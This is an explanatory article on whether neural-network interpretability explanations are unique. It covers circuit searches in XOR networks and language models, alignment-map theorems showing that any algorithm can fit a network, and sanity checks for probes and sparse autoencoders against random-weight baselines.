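The what-then-where strategy uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. With n possible inputs there are n² ways to choose a base b and a source s. For each variable in the algorithm,

IIA = (1/n²) Σ 1[alg(b, s) = net(b, s)]

Here alg(b, s) and net(b, s) are the outputs of the algorithm and the network on b after the matching swaps from s. For larger networks, researchers estimate the score from a random sample of pairs.

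### Every explanation of an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. A network without a hidden layer can't compute XOR, so this one had to compute an intermediate result, which an explanation of the network should identify.

The circuit-first search went as follows:

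1. They listed every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections with a path from an input to the output.
2. They deleted everything outside the circuit, ran what remained as a separate network, and kept the circuits with zero error.
3. They worked through each surviving circuit layer by layer and listed every logic gate (AND, OR and so on) that was consistent with each neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to the neurons before it.

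Step 2 left 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each and 45,543 in total. The search excluded interpretations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1. It also excluded any in which several neurons together carry one gate, so the true number is higher.

The algorithm-first search took two hand-picked algorithms for XOR and tried to match their intermediate gates to every possible set of neurons. It found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm. These mappings have an IIA of 1 and are not already covered by a broader mapping.

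A second XOR network of the same size shows how two explanations can conflict. It had 59 perfect circuits, one of which had 24 interpretations. The table below describes two of these interpretations, which agree about the first hidden layer. In the table, I and II are the circuit's two neurons in the second hidden layer.

| Part of the circuit | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
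| Neuron I | The inputs are equal | Both inputs are 1 |
| Neuron II | At least one input is 0 | Exactly one input is 1 |
| Output | The opposite of neuron I | A copy of neuron II |

Both interpretations fit because each neuron has three levels of activation, while a logic gate has only two values. Neuron I's activation is lowest when exactly one input is 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when both are 1. A cutoff at 0.151 separates the lowest level from the other two, so the neuron seems to compute whether the inputs are equal. A cutoff at 0.397 separates the highest level from the other two, so it seems to compute whether both inputs are 1. The network itself contains no cutoff, and either choice passes the consistency test.

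These explanations disagree about which neuron the output depends on, and swapping activations could show which is wrong. Suppose the base input is 0, 1, the source input is 1, 1, and a researcher copies only neuron II's activation from the source run into the base run. The output should stay at 1 if the first explanation is right and change to 0 if the second is. The consistency test doesn't include this swap because it covers only activations that arise on ordinary inputs.

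Not every pair in the count conflicts in this way. Another of the 24 interpretations differs from the first only in its output when the inputs are unequal and both equal to 1, which can't happen. The algorithm-first results for the same network also include near-duplicates. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logic formulas for XOR and found perfect mappings for four. But the four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair are equivalent descriptions that use the same neurons with some of the 0s and 1s exchanged. Without the duplicates, there are two algorithms with six mappings in total. The large totals overstate the number of distinct explanations, but more than one remains.

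### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations from the circuit-first search and 8 from the algorithm-first search. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that excluded more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

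A network that has to perform more tasks with the same neurons has fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. The implications for language models are unclear, because they learn far more tasks but are also far larger.

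Training conditions mattered less. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate. So a perfect score doesn't show that training built the mechanism a researcher describes.

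They also tried a somewhat more realistic network, which learned to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too large to search completely, so they searched its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Combining any one of these with all the earlier layers gives a circuit that matches the full network on the images tested but simplifies it very little.

### Redundant pathways

Multiple circuits can fit one network when its output is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce it. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever the activations of two neurons add up to at least 1, and both neurons are at 1. If either neuron is set to zero, the other is still at 1 and the answer doesn't change. A researcher who tested only one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though setting both to zero changes the answer.

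Many programs that search for circuits delete a connection or neuron, check whether the output has changed, and keep the deletion if it hasn't. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce the output. A program that tests the first neuron first will delete it and then find that the second is indispensable. A program that starts with the second will delete that one and keep the first. Each program returns a correct one-neuron circuit, but the two circuits don't overlap.

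Some redundancy appears only when part of the network is disabled, unlike in the two-neuron example, where both pathways are active all along. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the "hydra effect", in which other attention heads contribute more when a researcher disables an important one. This makes the disabled head look less important than it is. An earlier team had found such backups in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, while studying the indirect object task, in which the model should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The backup heads do little until the main ones are disabled, and then they take over.

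### Circuits in language models

The networks in these exhaustive searches are tiny, and the results might not carry over to language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, searched exhaustively over only 12 neurons at a time. Asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, three small models correctly answered "Scar". When he replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is, the models answered "Simba". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

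A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in many cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Among the questions for which the full group changed the answer, this happened in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. This is a pilot study of about ten questions per model, and neurons that can change an answer aren't necessarily the ones that normally produce it.

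*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined whole circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (weights). The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again, and it should continue with the target. Makou and colleagues drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed them. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words. If the circuits differed between bands, it would be natural to conclude that the model has special machinery for rare words.

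They extracted the circuits with ACDC, a program that deletes connections one by one, as described above. Five models, five conditions and three fresh samples of words for each gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, but in the largest model, running ACDC again on new words from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band did. The researchers measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. The average overlap in that model was 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from the same band.

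Makou and colleagues then asked whether the differences had any effect. They started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, added those that appeared in only one band, and measured how much the accuracy rose. They defined transfer efficiency as

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the connections' own band)

The value ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, where a value near 0 would mean that the extra connections help only their own band and 1 would mean that they help every band equally. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common ones. Circuits had 99.0% to 101.7% of their original accuracy on fresh samples from their own band, although in the largest model only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions. In every model above 70 million parameters, adding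 the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuits.

A method that rated every pair of circuits as interchangeable would give the same results, so the researchers also tested theirs on mechanisms that really differed. They trained ten small models to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table, depending on the prompt's first symbol. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, a separate test that disabled groups of parts confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the average transfer efficiency between them was −0.06. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct, which makes the Pythia result much more convincing than the transfer figures alone would.

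Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions, moving activations between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt in at least 94% of swaps. This is weaker evidence of how the models compute the answer than the success rate suggests, because the swaps worked best late in the network, for example at layer 23 of 24, where the activation probably already contains the answer. A swap there would then succeed however the model had reached the answer.

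The study replicated its main finding on subject–verb agreement, with transfer efficiencies between 0.94 and 0.99. ACDC keeps or deletes a connection at every position in the text at once, so if two bands used the same connection at different positions, the transfer test would miss the difference.

The title's "one mechanism" can also be read in two ways. The model may have a single mechanism that ACDC cuts down differently each time, or it may have several pathways that each suffice. Makou and colleagues say their results directly support the claims that the search is unstable and that more than one minimal circuit exists. To show that the model contains independent pathways, someone would have to selectively disable several circuits.

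Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make the stronger claim that alternative circuits for the same task coexist in a model's normal operation, which they argue distinguishes their finding from the hydra effect. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any connection from the first. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96. Each chooses the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The weights clearly make both circuits possible, but each test switched off about 96% of the connections, which is far from normal operation. A search that selects among thousands of connections to get the right answer may have assembled a route that the intact model doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues raised the same concern about idle neurons.

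Some differences between circuits do seem to be real. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on how the sentence was phrased. Given the Pythia results, low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Low transfer is better evidence, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from different variants of one task can perform poorly on each other's examples. Makou and colleagues changed only which words appeared, while these studies changed the form of the task. A model could easily use the same mechanism for rare and common words but several mechanisms for different sentence patterns.

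Whether a researcher finds a stable circuit for a task can also depend on the size of the parts examined. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits in five models at two levels of detail. Circuits made of large components recur from one example to the next, but different tasks use mostly the same components. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

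### Preferring the simplest circuit

Choosing the smallest valid circuit rules out some of the alternatives. In the second XOR network, one of the two algorithms combines "at least one input is 1" with "not both inputs are 1". The other does the same and then checks again that at least one input is 1. The repeated check can't change the result, so it is reasonable to drop it.

Choosing the simplest explanation can still leave more than one. The shorter algorithm has two equally simple perfect mappings, which place "at least one input is 1" in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits about as small as possible and found one with three connections for the indirect object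 task. When they excluded any one of the three and searched again, they still found circuits that performed well.

We also have little reason to expect the smallest circuit to be the one the network uses, because ordinary training rewards correct outputs and doesn't penalize a computation for being spread out. Researchers can encourage smaller circuits by training models in which most weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes such a model, which uses a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections to decide how to close a quoted string in computer code. However, a circuit found in a sparse model may not be the one an ordinary model uses. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version of it trained further to be sparse. On two tasks, only about 40% to 50% of the most important attention heads were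 the same in both.

### Accounting for the excluded parts

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, drawn from the theory of causal abstraction. An explanation should account for every state of the network or show that whatever it leaves out makes no causal difference.

Researchers often test a circuit by deleting it and checking whether the rest of the network can still do the task. All 75 Pythia copying circuits pass this test, since deleting the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. The two GPT-2 circuits also pass, since deleting either reduces accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. But deleting the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, and the complete second circuit can do the task perfectly by itself. The rest of the network may fail because the 96 missing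 connections are essential, or because the thousands of other connections interfere. Either way, its failure doesn't show that it contains no other mechanism.

The test also does little to separate good circuits from bad ones. In *Query Circuits* (2025), circuits found by some search methods reproduced the model's behavior much better than those found by others, but the rest of the model performed poorly regardless of which method had found the deleted circuit.

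A full version of the standard would also require an explanation to predict the effect of changing any neuron, including neurons the explanation leaves out. This requirement would eliminate at least one of the two conflicting XOR explanations. It could also eliminate some of the 159 perfect mappings, because IIA tests only the neurons that a mapping assigns a role. Méloux and colleagues recommend this direction but did not count how many of their explanations would meet the requirement.

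### Accepting whatever predicts and controls

On the pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. It succeeds if it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. Méloux and colleagues consider this position legitimate and add that researchers who take it should state their goals, because those goals determine what counts as success. The Pythia copying circuits support this view. If they all work on the same inputs, a researcher who wants to know which connections suffice for copying loses little by using any of them.

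The reply is weaker when the inputs change. Wu, Tonin and Cevher point out that a task can be phrased in countless ways and that different phrasings activate different circuits, so nobody can reliably predict how adjusting a circuit will affect an untested phrasing. They tried sparse training but found no strong evidence that it solves the problem.

Researchers can also gain some control over a model without understanding much about it. In a separate experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when he replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from questions about other countries, almost nothing changed, because the values were nearly the same for every question. So although these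 neurons affect the answer, there is no evidence that they store facts about individual capitals.

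## Mappings flexible enough to make any algorithm fit

The exhaustive searches of XOR networks found tens of thousands of explanations even though they matched logic gates to neurons only by putting a cutoff on each neuron's activation. In larger networks, a variable of an algorithm often spreads over many neurons, so researchers use a program to learn which activations count as which states of the algorithm. They call this rule the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task.

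### Causal abstraction

The usual standard for saying that an algorithm describes a network is causal abstraction. Intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

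Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ maps the network's states to the algorithm's states, and ω maps interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm.

In the earlier example of the network that adds three integers, swapping in the activations for 4 + 5 and then translating the result gives a stored sum of 9 and an output of 12. Translating the swap into "set the sum to 9" and then running the algorithm gives the same values. The two routes must agree for every intervention under consideration. *Causal Abstraction* presents the theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

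The strictest mappings assign each variable its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built example for the hierarchical equality task, where the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. In their network, two hidden units have equal activations exactly when the first pair matches, and two others have equal activations exactly when the second pair matches. In a network trained on the task, researchers found no set of neurons that matched either comparison until they rotated the axes of a hidden layer.

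### Learning the map

An alignment map φ, such as a rotation, turns a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates, and its inverse φ⁻¹ turns them back. To swap a variable, a researcher applies φ to the activations from the base and source inputs, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, applies φ⁻¹, and lets the network finish its run.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns φ as follows:

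1. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. The program draws a base input and a source input and makes the swap using the current φ.
3. It works out what the algorithm would output after the matching swap.
4. It adjusts φ to make the network more likely to give that output, without changing the network's weights, and repeats the process with new inputs.

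If y is the algorithm's output after the swap, the program minimizes

loss = −Σ log p(y | base, swap)

where p is the probability the network gives to y. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs.

Training tests only the final output, so a low loss has to serve as evidence that the chosen coordinates encode the variable. In the original method, φ was an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the axes but not bend them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't include this restriction.

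### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues removed the restriction. They proved that any algorithm is a perfect abstraction of any network, for interchange interventions, if five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All texts qualify, as do all digital images of a given size.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
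3. In every layer, for each possible output, at least one setting of the activations makes the network give that output without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms for the task the network performs, so the result does not imply that a network that adds numbers can be mapped to an algorithm that sorts lists. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if rounding is ignored. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption fails for language models that cannot produce certain words whatever their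 activations are, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The proof builds a map for each layer in turn. The map assigns a code to each activation that the layer can have before anyone intervenes on it. Any single coordinate of the code is enough to identify the whole activation. Such a code exists because there are only countably many of these activations but uncountably many real numbers. A lookup table can then convert the coordinate assigned to any variable into that variable's value. The spare coordinate also records the layer's entire input.

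A swap combines coordinates from different runs, so it can produce a code that the layer never has otherwise. The inverse map has to turn this code into some activation, which has not yet been specified. The code contains the values of all the variables after the swap, so it determines what the algorithm would output. The activation can be chosen so that the rest of the network gives that output. By the third assumption, at least one such activation exists, and because networks are continuous, all activations in a small region around it give the same output. The region contains uncountably many activations and there are only countably many new codes, so each code can have its own activation and the map remains reversible.

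In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm's computation. The later layers only need to be able to produce each possible answer, because the inverse map selects the activation that leads to the right one. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

### AND or OR in the same layer

A small example shows how much the map can do. Suppose the first layer of an XOR network has two neurons with random weights, and the later layers turn their activations into the correct answer. The activations might be:

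| Input | Activations | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.3, −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | −0.5, 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.6, −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The layer has a different state for each of the four inputs, so a lookup table can map those states to the values of AND, OR, or any of the other 14 functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each input. So far, this only labels the states and doesn't predict the effects of interventions.

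One algorithm for XOR stores the AND of the two inputs and outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and the stored value is 0. Another stores their OR and outputs 1 if the stored value is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. If the base input is 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 1, replacing the stored AND with its value from the source input should change the output from 1 to 0, while doing the same with the stored OR should leave it at 1.

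To make these swaps work, φ can give the four inputs, in the order of the table, the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first coordinate holds the variable and the second records the base input. The swap above produces (4, 2), which is not the code of any input. φ⁻¹ must send (4, 2) to activations from which the later layers output 0 for the AND algorithm, or 1 for the OR algorithm. There are 12 such mixed codes, and each needs its own pair of activations. If the later layers can give both outputs, each from a region of activations, there is room for all 12 under either algorithm.

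Both algorithms then have an IIA of 100%, although they predict different outputs for 10 of the 12 swaps between different inputs. The same network can match both because "copying AND" and "copying OR" put different activations into it.

### Perfect scores in random networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a program could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. One used individual neurons, one was linear as in the original DAS, and one was nonlinear, using a reversible neural network.

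The first task was hierarchical equality, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons that was more than 99% accurate. One proposed algorithm compared both pairs of objects before combining the results, and another stored only the first comparison. With linear maps, the IIA of both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stops storing the comparisons. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex maps gave the algorithm that compared both pairs an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

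A third algorithm, which stored a copy of the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map couldn't exceed 55% even on its own 1.28 million training examples, but when given only 1,000 examples, it learned them with more than 99% accuracy. The map was probably too small to learn the complicated function that the proof requires, although it could memorize a short list. Geiger and colleagues emphasize how hard it was to find such maps, but that difficulty applies mainly to this algorithm.

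In the indirect object task, a model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four, and the IIA was 100% for versions with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because it assumes a network that performs the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps followed the model's accuracy more closely. Other random seeds mostly gave the same results, but the maps failed for one model, possibly because their training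 was not tuned to it.

The maps were tested on new sentences, so memorized sentences cannot explain the scores, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even a complex map failed on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map scored fairly high. This suggests that the trained model encodes the sentence pattern similarly for different names, while the map for the random model had learned something about particular names. This is the paper's best evidence that alignment can distinguish a real mechanism from an artifact, though it comes from one algorithm and one model. It does not show that a wrong algorithm for the same task would also fail on new names.

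### Rocks that compute

Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that on a loose enough definition of "implements", almost any physical system implements almost any computation. A rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms in the sun. If someone labels the first state A, the second B and the third A again, the rock has gone through the same sequence as a machine that alternates between A and B. Different labels would match the rock to a different machine.

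A natural reply, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains, is that a mapping must fit both what the system did in one run and counterfactuals, meaning what it would have done in other circumstances. A calculator that shows 12 for 9 + 3 would have shown 13 for 9 + 4, and nothing comparable holds for the rock. David Chalmers developed this reply and added that the computation's states should have parts, each corresponding to a part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between them.

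This reply rules out the bare lookup table for the XOR layer, which labels four states and has no consequences for swaps. The theorem still stands, because its full construction gives the right result for every interchange intervention and gives each variable its own coordinate. Geiger and colleagues therefore call the result an even stronger triviality argument than the old ones. Putnam had also argued that the counterfactuals themselves can be mapped, because whoever does the mapping can define a state as "either this or that or that".

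Someone could read Chalmers more strictly, so that a part must be a group of neurons and not a coordinate calculated from the whole layer. That would exclude the theorem's maps, but it would also exclude the rotation that revealed the two comparisons in the trained equality network, and most researchers would want to keep that rotation. Allowing the rotation but not the lookup table requires a rule about which maps are acceptable, and the demand for counterfactuals doesn't provide one.

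Geiger and colleagues accept that this definition of implementation is easy to satisfy, but argue that only some implementations explain anything. One of their examples is a circuit for the equality task that compares the first two objects and, in the same step, computes the final answer. It never compares the second two, but the first comparison and the final answer together determine the result of that comparison, so a relabeling turns the circuit into the ordinary algorithm that compares both pairs. Many people would deny that the circuit runs that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues attribute such intuitions to the expectation that a good explanation should help predict behavior on new inputs. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing both pairs should also be able to solve it when arrows replace the faces.

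### Dormant pathways

Linear maps are too limited for the theorem's construction, but they can still make a network do something it doesn't do on its own. In the toy copying network that Makelov's and Wu's groups disagreed about, swapping only the component along the diagonal between the two idle units changes the output to the source's value. But swapping both units completely leaves the output unchanged, because the one connected to the output is zero on every input.

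Checking for unusually large changes wouldn't catch this. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that if Δ is the difference between the source and base activations and d is a direction of length 1, the swap adds d(d·Δ), which is never longer than Δ. In the toy network, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the swap moves the two idle units by about 2.83, while the full difference in those units between the two inputs has length 4.

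*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes more useful checks. A researcher can remove the part of the direction that has no causal connection to the output, then swap only what remains. If the effect stays about as large, that is evidence against the illusion. In the toy network, this leaves only the connected unit, and the effect disappears. A researcher can also measure how much activations vary along each part of the direction on ordinary inputs, since they will hardly vary along a dormant part.

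The problem also arises in language models. On the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues measured the gap between a model's scores for the two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, swapping along one direction in an MLP layer, which processes each position in the text separately, reduced this gap by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's entire output increased it by 8%. This comparison suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because different parts of a layer can push the output in opposite directions. Even a direction that Makelov and colleagues validated as real had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at its location.

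Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. In Sutter and colleagues' summary of the reply, the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating interventions, and whether the effects count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. This is a good defense of claims about what an intervention can make a network do, but claims about how the network normally produces its answers need more support. The checks for dormant pathways are relevant to those claims.

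### Which maps to allow

The simplest way to avoid the problem the theorem exposes is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that networks encode variables linearly, in directions or flat subspaces that a rotation can isolate. One reason to expect this is that a layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of its input activations, which makes linearly encoded information easy to read. Researchers have used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and truthfulness. But most of that work assumed linearity from the start, so while it shows that linear encodings are common, it reveals little about variables encoded in other ways. Networks also apply non-linear functions, so there is no general reason why they must encode every variable linearly.

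Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols are one clear exception. They can store each symbol's identity in the direction of an activation and its position in the activation's size, so activations for the same symbol at different positions lie on one line. Other apparent exceptions are less clear. One group found a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, but later work found a linear one. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that linearity is about whether features add and scale, and that one feature can take up several dimensions. If so, a rotation could isolate the plane that contains the circle. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, but researchers have mostly searched with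 linear maps.

Another remedy is to allow non-linear maps and penalize their complexity. This assumes that the network's real encodings are simple by whatever measure the penalty uses. The Pythia results give this some support, because maps with only one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training, while the random model needed deeper ones. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies an extra layer. Researchers who trained probes faced the same trade-off and proposed several measures of complexity without settling on one.

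A comparison with a null network, such as one with random weights, avoids having to choose an exchange rate. If an eight-layer map scores 100% on a random model, the same score on a trained model is no evidence for the algorithm. But the comparison assumes that both networks' activations are equally easy for a map to use. Sutter and colleagues found a counterexample in their two smallest Pythia models, which scored lower after training than with random weights. The researchers suggest that these models' activations became concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make it harder for the map to extract the information it needs. If so, a trained network can score lower than a random one for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

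Testing on new kinds of input requires fewer assumptions about how the model encodes information, though the choice of inputs matters. The map for the random Pythia model passed when new sentences used familiar names but failed when the names were new. Geiger and colleagues describe related work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the variant gave the price in Turkish lira. An algorithm that passes such a test has predicted something that the alignment map was not trained to produce.

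## Probes and sparse autoencoders trained on the model's own activations

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are usually trained without interventions, but like alignment maps, they can score well on networks with random weights. A high score therefore means little until researchers compare it with the score from the same procedure on an untrained network.

### What goes into the training

To train a probe for whether a film review is positive, a researcher would:

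1. Run the network on some reviews and record the activation h at one layer for each.
2. Label each review, with y = 1 for positive and y = 0 for negative.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
4. Measure its accuracy on reviews left out of the training.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

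p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimize

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For example, a total of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82, which adds 0.20 to the loss if the label is "positive" and 1.70 if it is "negative".

An SAE uses no labels. In the standard form, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each non-zero entry:

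z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a ReLU, and the columns of W_dec are the directions, or features. Training minimizes the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes large or numerous entries in z, and the researcher chooses λ to balance the two terms. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

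| Comes from | Probe | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Activations | Activations |
| The researcher | Labels, examples, layer, type of classifier | Texts, layer, dictionary size, sparsity |
| Chance | Which examples are in the sample | Starting weights, order of the texts |

The sparsity penalty can shape the features as much as the network does. Suppose a network represents "red" as one unit along one axis and "square" as one unit along another. A dictionary with those two features encodes a red square with entries of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A feature pointing halfway between the axes reconstructs the same activation with a single entry of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If red squares are common, the loss favors a "red square" feature, even if every later layer handles color and shape separately.

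### Decodable, used and represented as true

People take a probe's success to support three different claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning a classifier can recover it from the activations. Accuracy on new examples supports this claim directly.

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information about a property, but testing the stronger claim that the network uses that information requires an intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can detect information a network carries along from its input but doesn't use.

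The third claim is that the model represents something as true. Suppose a user asks a language model to continue a novel in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model has to keep track of this, so a probe might decode "the tower is in Rome", and changing that part of the activation might make the model put the characters in another city. The information would be decodable and used, but the model could still place the tower in Paris outside the story.

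A probe for truth has a similar problem. If it is trained on simple factual statements, the true ones are probably also the ones that most people would accept or that appear most often in print, so the probe could learn either of those properties and be just as accurate. Examples of popular misconceptions would separate "true" from "widely believed", but the probe could still depend on some other correlate that the new examples share. The claim that a model represents a statement as true also implies, at the least, that this state should affect its answers to related questions, including in other contexts.

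### Control tasks

Researchers noticed early on that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading it from the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps to predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which tag. They defined

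selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on grammar and 90% on random tags has a selectivity of 5 points, so its grammar score is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer did about as well as linear probes on grammar but were much better at memorizing random tags, which was a reason to prefer linear probes.

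A control task changes the labels but not the network, so it measures how much the probe can memorize. It doesn't show whether the network learned the property in training, because the probe may be able to predict the property from the words alone. Researchers can test whether the network learned it by keeping the original labels and changing the network.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise give about 50 false positives.

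*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions in which the activations varied. Some correlations passed the 5% threshold, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

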